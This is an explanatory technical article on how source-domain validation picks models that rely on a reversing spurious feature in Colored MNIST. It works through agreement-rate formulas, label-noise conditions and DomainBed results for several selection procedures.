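# Why validation on source domains picks the wrong model when a spurious correlation reverses

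## Choosing a predictor for data that cannot be seen in advance

Domain generalisation is the problem of building a predictor from data gathered in some settings and using it in a setting that supplied no data. For example, a company might train a classifier on labelled scans from two hospitals and install it in a third. Each hospital's scans form a *domain*, a body of data with its own probability distribution. The first two are *source domains*, and the third is the *target domain*.

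Suppose the company has trained twenty models that differ in learning rate, batch size and perhaps training algorithm. It has labelled scans from both source hospitals but no scans from the target, labelled or not, and it must pick one model for the product. Each of the twenty is a *candidate*. Twenty is a realistic number. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared fourteen training algorithms in DomainBed, a software testbed they released, and drew twenty random settings for every algorithm and target domain. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does the same. A candidate can also be a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, had 51 checkpoints to choose from in each run.

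The usual way to choose a predictor is *source validation*. The company sets aside part of the labelled data from the source domains, measures every candidate's accuracy on it, and deploys the most accurate one. This works well in most of machine learning, and the reason it works also explains when it fails.

### Why held-out accuracy is usually a good guide

Developers usually divide labelled data into three parts. They fit models to the training data, compare them on the validation data, and keep the test data until the end to estimate how well the chosen model performs. They separate the data because a large model can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them reveals little about its accuracy on new ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the holdout method, which is used in the hope that the held-out set will act as a fresh sample for every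 model. In domain generalisation, the test data come from the target domain. Researchers running a benchmark have these data, but the company in the example does not.

A short calculation shows how much a fresh sample is worth. Let a validation set contain n independent examples from some distribution, and let a candidate classify a share a of that distribution correctly. If the developer fixed the candidate without using these examples, each one is like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability a. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the observed accuracy â can stray:

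Pr( |â − a| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With k candidates, the probability that at least one of them strays by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that total to α and solving gives

ε = √( ln(2k/α) / 2n )

Colored MNIST, the dataset described below, has 70,000 images. If three domains share them equally and a fifth of each source domain goes to validation, two source domains yield about 9,300 validation images. For twenty candidates and α = 0.05, ε is 0.019. So with 95% probability, every validation score is within 1.9 percentage points of the true accuracy, and the top scorer is at most 3.8 points worse than the best candidate, since its own score may be 1.9 points too high and the best candidate's 1.9 too low. With two thousand candidates, ε rises only to about 0.025, because it depends on the logarithm of k. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this bound for accuracy averaged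 over several source domains.

The bound depends on two conditions. The first is that the developer built the candidates without using the validation data. Repeated tuning against the same held-out set violates this condition, and fresh validation data would fix the problem. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives an error of order √(log(k)/n) for independently chosen models, compared with a bias of up to √(k/n) under a simple strategy that exploits earlier scores.

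The other condition is that the deployment data follow the same distribution as the validation data, and collecting more source data does not help meet it. The a in the inequality is accuracy on the *source* distribution. A validation set of a million source images would let us estimate a almost exactly, but accuracy in the third hospital would be as uncertain as before.

Developers often meet this condition by shuffling their data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shuffled the data so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes held-out accuracy a reliable predictor of accuracy on more data from the same mixture. It also discards the record of how the data vary between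 writers, which a developer would want before trying the model on a new writer.

Model selection can still succeed when the distribution changes, because it only needs to rank the candidates correctly. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, points out that a bias of ten percentage points leaves the order intact if it affects every model equally. If the third hospital's scanner is noisier and lowers every candidate's accuracy by ten points, the product will perform worse than the company expected, but the company will still have picked the right candidate. Selection picks the wrong candidate when there is a *ranking reversal*, where the candidate that is better on the sources is worse on the target. In the extreme case, *below-chance inversion*, the selected candidate is wrong on the target more often than a coin toss would be.

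### Generalisation, adaptation and the need for an assumption

Domain generalisation differs from domain adaptation in what data the developer has at training time. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's account, a developer doing unsupervised domain adaptation has labelled data from the source domains and unlabelled data from the target, while one doing domain generalisation has no target data. The company has an adaptation problem if the third hospital sends a few thousand scans without diagnoses, and a generalisation problem if the product must ship before that hospital has produced any scans. WILDS, a collection of benchmark datasets for distribution shift, also distinguishes domain generalisation, where the training and test domains are disjoint, from subpopulation shift, where the same domains appear in training and test but in different proportions.

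Without any data from the target domain, no selection rule can be safe in general. Liu and colleagues give a brief proof. If two candidates, A and B, assign different labels to some image, one possible target domain contains only that image with A's label correct, and another contains only that image with B's label correct. The source data are identical in both cases, so a rule based only on source data makes the same choice in both and is wrong in at least one. A rule that picks at random also cannot be right with certainty in both.

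Although the example is contrived, anyone who selects a model without target data relies on an assumption about how the target relates to the sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies a selection method. In *leave-one-domain-out validation*, the developer trains on all source domains but one, scores the model on the one left out, repeats this for each domain and averages the scores. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this method assumes source and target domains are drawn from the same population of domains, while source validation assumes source and target examples follow similar distributions. *Oracle selection* picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on labelled target data. It needs no such assumption, but the company cannot use it without that data. Researchers use it to find out whether any of the candidates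 was good.

### Features that predict the label for the wrong reason

The similarity assumption fails most damagingly when a feature that predicts the label in the sources predicts it differently in the target. Arjovsky and colleagues give a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs that mostly show cows in green pasture and camels in desert. The network reaches a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

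The image background is a *spurious feature*, one whose relation to the label changes between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Such a correlation can still be real in the available data. In their example, 80% of the cow pictures from one country might show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. Green indicates a cow in both countries, and held-out photographs from either would confirm it, so a developer cannot find the problem by checking source accuracy more carefully. Ordinary training does not remove it either, because *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which minimises average error over the pooled source data, puts weight on any feature that lowers that average, including the background.

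On the beach, the background merely stops being useful. It would be misleading in a target country where cows graze on dry scrub and camels stand in irrigated fields. Green would then indicate a camel, and a network that classified animals by landscape would do worse than guessing.

### Building Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset in which this happens to test invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to discard features whose relation to the label varies between domains. They started with the grey images of MNIST and modified each one as follows.

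1. Assign a preliminary label from the digit: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the preliminary label with probability 0.25. The result is the recorded label, which counts as the correct answer in both training and scoring.
3. Copy the recorded label to make a colour code, and flip the copy with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in one source domain, 0.1 in the other, 0.9 in the target.
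4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The *shape rule* predicts 0 for a digit from 0 to 4 and 1 otherwise. The *colour rule* predicts 1 for red and 0 for green. The *agreement rate* of a feature in a domain is the share of that domain's examples for which the feature's rule predicts the recorded label. Shape has an agreement rate of 0.75 in every domain because of the flips in step 2. Colour has agreement rates of 0.8 and 0.9 in the source domains and 0.1 in the target domain.

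The design depends on the label noise in step 2. Without it, a model that read digits perfectly would score 100% in every domain, no colour-based model could beat it on the source domains, and source validation would pick the right model. The order of the steps also matters, because colour is based on the label *after* the flip and so carries information about the noise that the digit's shape cannot supply. For example, a 7 with the recorded label 0 is usually green in the source domains.

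The rows below are made up to show the combinations that can arise. They are too few to reproduce the rates.

| Domain (colour agreement) | Digit | Preliminary label | Recorded label | Colour | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (0.9) | 3 | 0 | 0 | green | right | right |
| Source (0.9) | 7 | 1 | 1 | red | right | right |
| Source (0.9) | 8 | 1 | 0 | green | right | wrong |
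| Source (0.8) | 1 | 0 | 0 | green | right | right |
| Source (0.8) | 5 | 1 | 1 | green | wrong | right |
| Source (0.8) | 4 | 0 | 1 | red | right | wrong |
| Target (0.1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | red | wrong | right |
| Target (0.1) | 9 | 1 | 1 | green | wrong | right |
| Target (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | green | wrong | wrong |
| Target (0.1) | 6 | 1 | 1 | red | right | right |

Colored MNIST is unusual among the benchmarks in this field because a change of domain alters the relation between image and label. In the other six datasets of DomainBed, a change of domain alters what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to which image, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) observe in the first version of their paper. Colored MNIST is also synthetic, so researchers know beforehand which feature will carry over. These two properties make it a clear example of the problem but a poor guide to how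 often the problem occurs in practice.

### Reading the domain names

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz name the three Colored MNIST domains "+90%", "+80%" and "-90%", which are easy to mistake for correlation coefficients. The names refer to how often colour agrees with the label, at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The minus sign means that colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time. If two binary variables are balanced and take the values −1 and +1, their correlation is the average of their product. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so an agreement rate of r gives a correlation of r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1. The labels in Colored MNIST are close to balanced, so the correlations are about 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8.

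| Name | Colour-flip probability | Colour agreement | Correlation of colour with label | Shape agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "+90%" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| "+80%" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| "-90%" | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.75 |

Published descriptions of these domains are careless. The 2020 version of the DomainBed paper labels them by flip probability (0.1, 0.2 and 0.9) in its results, but its appendix states that colour "bears correlation d with the label" and misprints 0.2 as 0.3. Read literally, the appendix would make colour most reliable in the 0.9 domain, where it is wrong 90% of the time. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the correlations as +0.9, +0.8 and −0.9, which would literally mean agreement rates of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.05. Its experiments used DomainBed, though, so the domains are presumably the usual ones.

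DomainBed uses each of the three domains as the target in turn. When the target is "-90%", colour agrees with the recorded label more often than shape does in both of the remaining domains. A candidate that relies on colour therefore scores better in source validation than one that relies on shape, but it is wrong about nine times in ten on the target.

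## Calculating which rule source validation will choose

The colour rule and the shape rule are extremes. A trained network usually relies on both features to some degree, so the company's twenty candidates would fall at various points between the two rules. A short calculation gives the accuracy at every such point in the sources and the target.

### Accuracy and reliance on colour

Let a be the agreement rate of shape and q the agreement rate of colour. On Colored MNIST, a is 0.75 in every domain, while q averages 0.85 over the two source domains and is 0.10 in the target. The label and the colour are flipped independently, so the probability of each combination of shape being right or wrong and colour being right or wrong is the product of the two individual probabilities.

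| Case | Probability | Sources (q = 0.85) | Target (q = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features right | aq | 0.6375 | 0.075 |
| Only shape right | a(1 − q) | 0.1125 | 0.675 |
| Only colour right | (1 − a)q | 0.2125 | 0.025 |
| Both wrong | (1 − a)(1 − q) | 0.0375 | 0.225 |

When colour and shape point to the same label, assume that every candidate predicts that label. Candidates then differ only in the two middle rows, where the features disagree. Suppose a candidate follows colour in a share s of the disagreements and shape in the rest. It is right in all of the first row, in a share 1 − s of the second and in a share s of the third, so

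accuracy = aq + (1 − s)·a(1 − q) + s·(1 − a)q = a + s(q − a)

The aq terms cancel. The formula holds whether or not the two features err independently, because the probability that only colour is right minus the probability that only shape is right is always q − a. Independence matters only for the sampling error calculated later.

With the Colored MNIST rates, accuracy is 0.75 + 0.10s on the sources and 0.75 − 0.65s on the target.

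| Share of disagreements decided by colour (s) | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shape rule) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| 1 (colour rule) | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A simple candidate that fits the middle row predicts 1 whenever colour and shape disagree. It follows colour on red images of low digits and shape on green images of high digits, and each kind of image makes up about half of the disagreements.

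Each point of accuracy gained on the sources lowers target accuracy by 6.5 points, since −0.65 / 0.10 = −6.5. In general the slope is (target q − a) / (source q − a), so it gets steeper as colour's advantage on the sources gets smaller. A small difference in source validation can therefore accompany a large difference on the target. If two candidates score 83% and 84% in source validation, a developer might treat them as interchangeable and choose on speed or memory use, but on the target the first would score 23% and the second 16.5%.

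Source validation chooses the colour rule however the source domains are weighted, because the colour rule scores 0.80 in one domain and 0.90 in the other, while the shape rule scores 0.75 in both. The source-accuracy rule in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* weights each source domain equally and selects the earliest checkpoint with the highest average. Pooling the images instead would give larger domains more weight but would not change the choice.

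No function of these two features can be more accurate on the sources than the colour rule. The features disagree on 32.5% of source examples. Colour is right and shape wrong on 21.25% of source examples, which is about 65% of the disagreements, so following shape instead of colour never improves a candidate's accuracy. A candidate that detects both features perfectly and combines them optimally therefore makes the same predictions as one that ignores the digit.

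### When the ranking reverses and when accuracy falls below chance

Source validation picks the wrong end of the range whenever q − a changes sign between the sources and the target. If colour is more accurate on the sources, the ranking reverses whenever the target q is below 0.75.

Source validation can pick the wrong rule even when the correlation weakens without reversing. If colour agrees with the label 60% of the time in the target, their correlation is still positive, at 0.2. Accuracy there is 0.75 − 0.15s, so the colour rule scores 60% and the shape rule 75%. Source validation still picks the colour rule, which is 15 points less accurate on the target.

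Below-chance inversion is a stricter condition. The colour rule's accuracy on the target is q, so it does worse than chance only if q is below 0.5.

| Target q | Correlation of colour with label | Colour rule | Shape rule | Effect of choosing the colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | gains 5 points |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | loses 15 points |
| 0.40 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.75 | loses 35 points, below chance |
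| 0.10 | −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.75 | loses 65 points, below chance |

A candidate that follows colour in only a fraction s of disagreements falls below chance when s exceeds 0.25 / (0.75 − q). For the "-90%" target, this threshold is 0.385, so following colour in two out of five disagreements is enough.

The milder failure may be harder to notice. A company would probably find out within days if its product was wrong nine times in ten. If the product was right 60% of the time, the company could blame noisier scans or harder cases, and would have no particular reason to suspect that it had discarded a candidate with 75% accuracy.

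*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* studies when accuracy on a new domain is good evidence that a model has learned causal features, and reaches a similar condition. It is sufficient for the non-causal correlations to reverse in the new domain, or for their signal to become weak enough relative to noise. The second case corresponds to the row with q = 0.60.

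Colour wins source validation only if its average agreement with the label across the source domains is above 0.75. An experiment in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) happens to test this by adding a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. With a "+70%" domain among the sources, average colour agreement is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80, so colour should still win by the formula. With a "-80%" domain instead, where colour agrees with the label 20% of the time, the average is 0.63 and shape should win. The results fit these predictions, as accuracy in the worst domain stayed far from the median with the "+70%" domain, while the gap mostly closed with the "-80%" domain. The experiment tests training and selection together, since ERM also responds to the average. By the formula, colour loses its lead once the reversed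 domain supplies about 15% of the validation images, so that domain could be smaller than the others.

The formula also covers the cases in which one of the other two domains is the target.

| Target | Average source q | Rule that wins on the sources | Its target accuracy | Target accuracy of the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "+90%" | 0.45 | shape | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| "+80%" | 0.50 | shape | 0.75 | 0.80 |
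| "-90%" | 0.85 | colour | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The ranking reverses for all three targets, but for the first two, source validation is only too cautious, which lowers accuracy by at most 15 points. If every pool contained both pure rules, source validation would average 53% over the three targets, while the better rule for each target would average 82%. About three quarters of that shortfall comes from the "-90%" target.

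### More validation data makes the wrong choice more certain

Validation accuracy comes from a finite sample, so the shape rule might sometimes beat the colour rule by chance. To calculate how often, we can score each validation image +1 if only the colour rule is right, −1 if only the shape rule is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the colour rule's lead in accuracy.

On the sources, a score of +1 has probability 0.2125 and a score of −1 has probability 0.1125, so the mean score is 0.10. The mean squared score is 0.325, so the variance is 0.325 − 0.10² = 0.315 and the standard deviation is about 0.56. With n images, the standard error of the lead is about 0.56/√n.

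| Validation images | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors | Probability that the shape rule ties or wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.056 | 1.8 | about 4.5% |
| 9,300 | 0.0058 | 17 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ |

Validation on only 100 images selects the colour rule about 19 times in 20. With the roughly 9,300 images that two source domains supply, it is practically certain to select it.

The Hoeffding bound from the previous section leads to the same conclusion when there are twenty candidates. It guarantees, with 95% probability, that the top scorer's source accuracy is at most 3.8 points below that of the best candidate. If the pool includes the colour rule, which has a source accuracy of 85%, the top scorer must have a source accuracy of at least 81.2%. This requires s to be at least 0.62, so the top scorer's target accuracy is at most 35%. A larger validation set raises the lower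 bound on source accuracy and lowers the upper bound on target accuracy towards 10%.

### How much label noise the failure needs

So far a has been fixed at 0.75, because the label noise rate is 0.25. At a noise rate of η, a = 1 − η. Colour's agreement does not depend on η, since the colour code is a copy of the *recorded* label. The colour rule therefore wins on the sources only if

q > 1 − η

or, equivalently, if the label noise rate is higher than the colour-flip rate. With q at 0.85, colour wins when more than 15% of labels are noisy. At 10% noise, shape would score 90% on the sources and source validation would choose correctly, even though colour still reverses in the target.

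Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested this in an appendix to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), a study of hospital data. They varied three quantities in Colored MNIST, one at a time: the label noise rate η, the average colour-flip rate β of the two source domains, and the difference δ between the two flip rates. The source domains flip colours at rates of β + δ/2 and β − δ/2. The standard dataset has η = 0.25, β = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, and the target's flip rate stayed at 0.9. For each training method and setting, they tried 20 random hyperparameter choices, then selected a model by accuracy on pooled source validation data or, as a comparison, on target validation data.

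The formula makes a definite prediction for each sweep under source validation.

| Quantity varied | Prediction for target accuracy | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise η | falls from about 85% to 10% as η passes 0.15 | marked drop above 0.15 |
| Average colour-flip rate β | rises from 10% to 75% as β passes 0.25 | decided increase above 0.25 |
| Difference between domains δ | no change, because average colour agreement stays at 1 − β | limited increase |

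Both turning points are where the calculation predicts. However, Zhang and colleagues retrained the networks at every setting, and ERM shifts its weight from one feature to the other at about the same point as source validation does. The sweeps therefore do not clearly show whether the wrong model was selected or the candidates were all bad. There is some evidence that selection itself matters, since the switch between the two features was most pronounced when they selected on source data.

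Methods such as invariant risk minimisation use differences between source domains to identify colour as unreliable, so a larger δ should help them. But in the sweep over δ, no method did significantly better than ERM under source validation. We would expect this from the formula, because a candidate that had learned to ignore colour would do worse on source validation than one that used it, whatever the value of δ.

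### Label noise that does not affect the misleading feature

The condition q > 1 − η depends on colour tracking the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. Something similar could happen in a hospital if staff record a diagnosis and then send the patient to a particular ward with its own scanner. The appearance of later scans would then match the recorded diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

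In the cow and camel example, however, mislabeling a photograph of a cow doesn't change the pasture behind it. Label noise therefore makes both the background and the animal's shape worse predictors of the recorded label.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse this second kind of noise. In their model the features are already in place when a share η of the labels flips at random. Let c be the rate at which colour agrees with the label before the flip. Its agreement with the recorded label is c(1 − η) + (1 − c)η, and shape's is 1 − η. Subtracting gives shape a lead of

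(1 − c)(1 − 2η)

which is positive whenever c is below 1 and η is below one half. So shape is always ahead on the sources, whatever the noise rate. If Colored MNIST copied its colours from the preliminary label, with the same flip rates, the colour rule would score 67.5% on the sources against 75% for shape, and source validation would make the right choice. A developer who suspects a spurious feature therefore needs to know how it came to match the labels, as well as how noisy the labels are.

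That result concerns accuracy over the whole distribution. Qiao and Low mainly argue that noise of this kind can still push ERM towards the spurious feature when the training set is finite. They consider linear classifiers with more weights than training examples. Such a classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, by memorising irrelevant details of each example. Many sets of weights achieve this, and gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squares.

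A classifier built on shape has to memorise the examples with flipped labels, of which there are nη among n. A classifier built on colour has to memorise n(1 − c + (2c − 1)η), which is larger by n(1 − c)(1 − 2η). If each memorised example adds about C to the squared total, the colour solution ends up smaller when using shape costs more than using colour by at least

n(1 − c)(1 − 2η)C

Qiao and Low assume that shape is harder to learn than the spurious feature, since spurious features are often simpler. Whether the model prefers the spurious feature depends on how large this difference is, and label noise lowers the threshold. For example, with 1,000 training examples and c = 0.99, relying on shape means memorising ten fewer examples when the labels are clean, but only five fewer when a quarter of them are noisy. In their simulation with these values of n and c, ERM correctly classified almost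 all the examples on which the spurious feature is misleading when there was no noise, but its errors on them rose sharply as noise increased. More training data reduced those errors, in line with the factor n in the bound.

More validation data would also help in this setting. With c = 0.99 and 25% noise, shape leads by half a percentage point on the sources, and the paired difference has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so about 1,600 validation images would put the lead at two standard errors. The difficulty comes earlier, because training may not produce a candidate that relies on shape. Qiao and Low's Colored MNIST experiments are relevant to that problem rather than to source validation, because they selected models using target data. In those experiments, ERM kept up with the invariance methods with almost no added noise and fell behind as noise increased.

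### What two features leave out

Even on Colored MNIST, colour and shape do not account for everything a network does. The ordinary network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained reached 87.4% accuracy in the source domains and 17.1% in the target. The target accuracy corresponds to an s of about 0.89, for which the formula gives a source accuracy of 83.9%. The measured source accuracy is higher than both this prediction and the 85% maximum for any combination of colour and shape. The excess presumably comes from memorised training images, which would not raise accuracy on held-out images.

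Memorisation can also produce a reversal by itself. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of widths from 16 to 2,048 on a version of Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label. Networks that did better on the training distribution also did better on the target when label noise was low, but did worse on it when noise was high. Colour agreed with the label on 35% of images in one source domain and 70% in the other, an average of 52.5%. By the two-feature formula, colour would be the more accurate feature on the source domains only if the noise rate exceeded 47.5%.

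Their explanation is that a network cannot use the digit's shape to fit a wrong label, so it puts weight on details irrelevant to the task. A shift in those details can then change its predictions. They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If a classifier puts weight on m irrelevant features, and the shift on average pushes those features against the weights, the probability that a correctly classified example with a small margin becomes misclassified approaches 1 as m grows. Fitting the noise seems to be essential, because in a parallel experiment on satellite images, source and target accuracy stayed positively related among networks that stopped short of fitting every noisy label.

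Sanyal and colleagues also find that more training data can lower target accuracy, which appears to contradict Qiao and Low. They simulated a linear classifier with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, whereas with clean labels both rose. The results differ mostly because the two studies used different targets. Sanyal and colleagues set the shift after training, moving each irrelevant feature in the direction that hurt that particular classifier, so the classifier became more vulnerable with each irrelevant feature it used. Qiao and Low changed only how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. Their target is closer to Colored MNIST and probably to a third hospital, since there is no reason to expect that hospital to differ from the first two in exactly the ways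 that would make one particular model fail.

The share s is also a simplification, because a real network's reliance on colour varies from image to image. It might classify a clearly written 7 by its shape but a smudged one by its colour. This barely affects the formula on Colored MNIST, because every domain has the same mix of clear and smudged digits, so the same average s applies to each. If the target images were blurrier, shape would be less accurate and the network would rely on colour more often, so both a and s would need separate values for each domain.

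The formula also doesn't determine which values of s occur among the candidates. That depends on which feature is easier to learn. Colour is much easier than shape on Colored MNIST, but Qiao and Low point out that gender may be harder to learn than hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature. They also note that networks pretrained on large image collections need fewer training steps and so have less opportunity to memorise noise. A classifier that uses colour and some shape information can have smaller weights than one that uses colour alone, so training may well produce an intermediate value of s.

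The spread of s in the pool limits how much target accuracy source validation can lose. If all twenty candidates follow colour in at least nine disagreements out of ten, their target accuracies lie between 10% and 16.5%, so even oracle selection would gain at most 6.5 points. Source validation does serious harm only when training has also produced a candidate that relies mainly on shape.

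## Running the standard selection procedures on Colored MNIST

The two-feature formula predicts the candidate that source validation will pick for the "-90%" target, but not how good the rejected candidates are. Finding that out requires training pools of real networks and measuring them on the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this with DomainBed, training 58,000 models on seven datasets and comparing three ways of choosing among them.

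### How DomainBed builds and scores a pool

For every algorithm and each of the three Colored MNIST targets, the steps are:

1. Shuffle each domain and split it into a large portion (80%) and a small one (20%).
2. Draw twenty hyperparameter settings at random and train a model with each on the large portions of the two source domains.
3. Choose one of the twenty with a selection procedure.
4. Measure the chosen model's accuracy on the large portion of the target domain.

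Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran all of this three times, with new splits, initial weights and settings each time, and reported the mean and its standard error. DomainBed's standard error therefore includes the variation from model selection, which some earlier papers left out when they reported error bars over random seeds.

Four of the fourteen algorithms, ERM and three others, are enough to show the pattern. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty when the best final classifier differs between source domains. V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021), penalises the variance of the average loss across source domains. Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) trains a second network to summarise the domain and passes the summary to the classifier along with each image.

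On Colored MNIST, the learning rate ranges from about 0.00003 to 0.0003 and the batch size from 8 to 512. For IRM and V-REx, the penalty weight ranges from 0.1 to 100,000, and the penalty takes full effect after a warm-up of 1 to 10,000 training steps. A pool of twenty IRM models therefore includes some that differ little from ERM and others in which the penalty dominates.

### The three procedures

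Source validation is the simplest:

1. Pool the small portions of the source domains and measure all twenty models on them.
2. Keep the most accurate model.

Validation on source domains assumes that target examples resemble source examples. To support this approach, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a theoretical result that bounds a classifier's target error by its source error plus a measure of how much the domains differ. When the correlation between colour and label reverses, the domains differ too much for such a bound to guarantee anything useful.

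Leave-one-domain-out validation needs extra training:

1. For each hyperparameter setting, train one additional model per source domain, leaving that domain out.
2. Score each additional model on the domain it did not train on, and average the scores.
3. Take the setting with the highest average and use the model trained with it on all the source domains.

The procedure is meant to select a model with high average accuracy over a population of domains that includes the sources and the target. Colored MNIST has only two source domains at a time, so each additional model trains on a single domain.

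Oracle selection uses labelled target data:

1. Train all twenty models for the same number of steps and keep only the final checkpoint of each.
2. Measure each one on the small portion of the target domain.
3. Keep the most accurate model.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark an algorithm, and they limit it to twenty queries, one per setting. They also recommend that researchers label oracle results as such and state how they restricted access to the target.

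### Results by target domain

The table gives mean target accuracy in per cent.

| Selection procedure | Algorithm | "+90%" | "+80%" | "-90%" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| | IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| | V-REx | 72.4 | 72.9 | 10.2 | 51.8 |
| | ARM | 82.0 | 76.5 | 10.2 | 56.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
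| | IRM | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| | V-REx | 50.2 | 50.5 | 10.1 | 36.9 |
| | ARM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.2 | 36.8 |
| Oracle | ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| | V-REx | 72.8 | 73.0 | 55.2 | 67.0 |
| | ARM | 84.9 | 76.8 | 27.9 | 63.2 |

With "-90%" as the target, all fourteen algorithms had an accuracy between 9.8% and 10.5% under source validation. Each algorithm had three repetitions, for a total of 42 selected models. The standard errors are at most 0.3 points, which is too small for any of these models to have avoided the colour rule.

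Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the algorithms behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty weight near zero. On Colored MNIST, those settings produce the models with the highest source accuracy, which is why the algorithms agree so closely. Source validation therefore keeps an IRM model in which the penalty had little effect and discards the ones in which it worked.

Results on the other two targets are quite different because the reversed domain is now among the sources. Colour agrees with the label in only about half of the pooled data, so both training and source validation favour shape. Accuracy is 72% to 73%, about as high as a network of this kind gets from shape alone. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on images with the colour removed, it scored 73.0% on the reversed domain, against a theoretical maximum of 75%.

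For these two targets, ERM does no better under oracle selection than under source validation. The colour rule would score 90% on the "+90%" domain, but no ERM candidate had learned it because colour barely predicted the label in the pooled training data. The ranking reversal predicted by the formula for these targets does no harm in practice, because the candidate pool contains only models from one end of the range.

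ERM's average of 51.5% comes from accuracies of 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%, so no target has an accuracy near it. The models had learned shape in two cases and colour in the third, but a reader who saw only the average, which is what DomainBed's main results table shows, might conclude that they were guessing. The formula predicted an average of 53%, assuming perfect recognition of digits.

ARM is the exception among the fourteen, with 82.0% and 76.5% on the first two targets. No rule based on shape alone can exceed 75%, so ARM must be using colour, and in the right direction. Its second network probably detects how colour relates to the label in the current domain. It can do this without labels because red mostly goes with high digits in one kind of source domain and with low digits in the other. When "-90%" is the target, colour relates to the label in the same way in both sources. ARM then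 has no examples from which to learn that the relationship can change, and its accuracy falls to 10.2%, like the rest.

### Why leave-one-domain-out validation does no better

Leaving a domain out tests each setting on a domain that the model has not encountered. How closely this resembles deployment depends on how the source domains differ from one another. The following table applies the agreement rates to three kinds of setting: those that produce models based on colour, those that produce models based on shape, and those that produce models that have learned nothing.

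| Target | Source domains | Colour | Shape | Nothing learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-90%" | "+90%", "+80%" | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "+90%" | "+80%", "-90%" | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "+80%" | "+90%", "-90%" | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the first row, a model that learned colour on "+90%" scores 80% on "+80%", and one that learned it on "+80%" scores 90% on "+90%". The average is 85%, the same as source validation would give. Colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both source domains, so training on one and testing on the other doesn't expose the problem, and the procedure again selects a model that relies on colour. Almost every algorithm ends up with about 10% test accuracy.

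V-REx penalizes the variance of the loss across source domains. When leave-one-domain-out validation leaves only one domain for training, that variance is zero whatever the model does, so the V-REx models trained for this validation are ordinary ERM models. Their scores cannot be used to choose the penalty weight. IRM's penalty does not vanish with a single domain, but it cannot detect differences between domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation therefore needs at least three source domains to test an invariance method itself.

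IRM's 23.1% average has a standard error of 10.7, far larger than the others in that column. If two of the three repetitions scored close to 10% and the third between 44% and 49%, the results would look like this, so the higher average probably comes from one lucky selection.

When the reversed domain is among the sources, leave-one-domain-out validation performs worse than source validation, with most results very close to 50%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not explain this, so the explanation below is an inference from the design.

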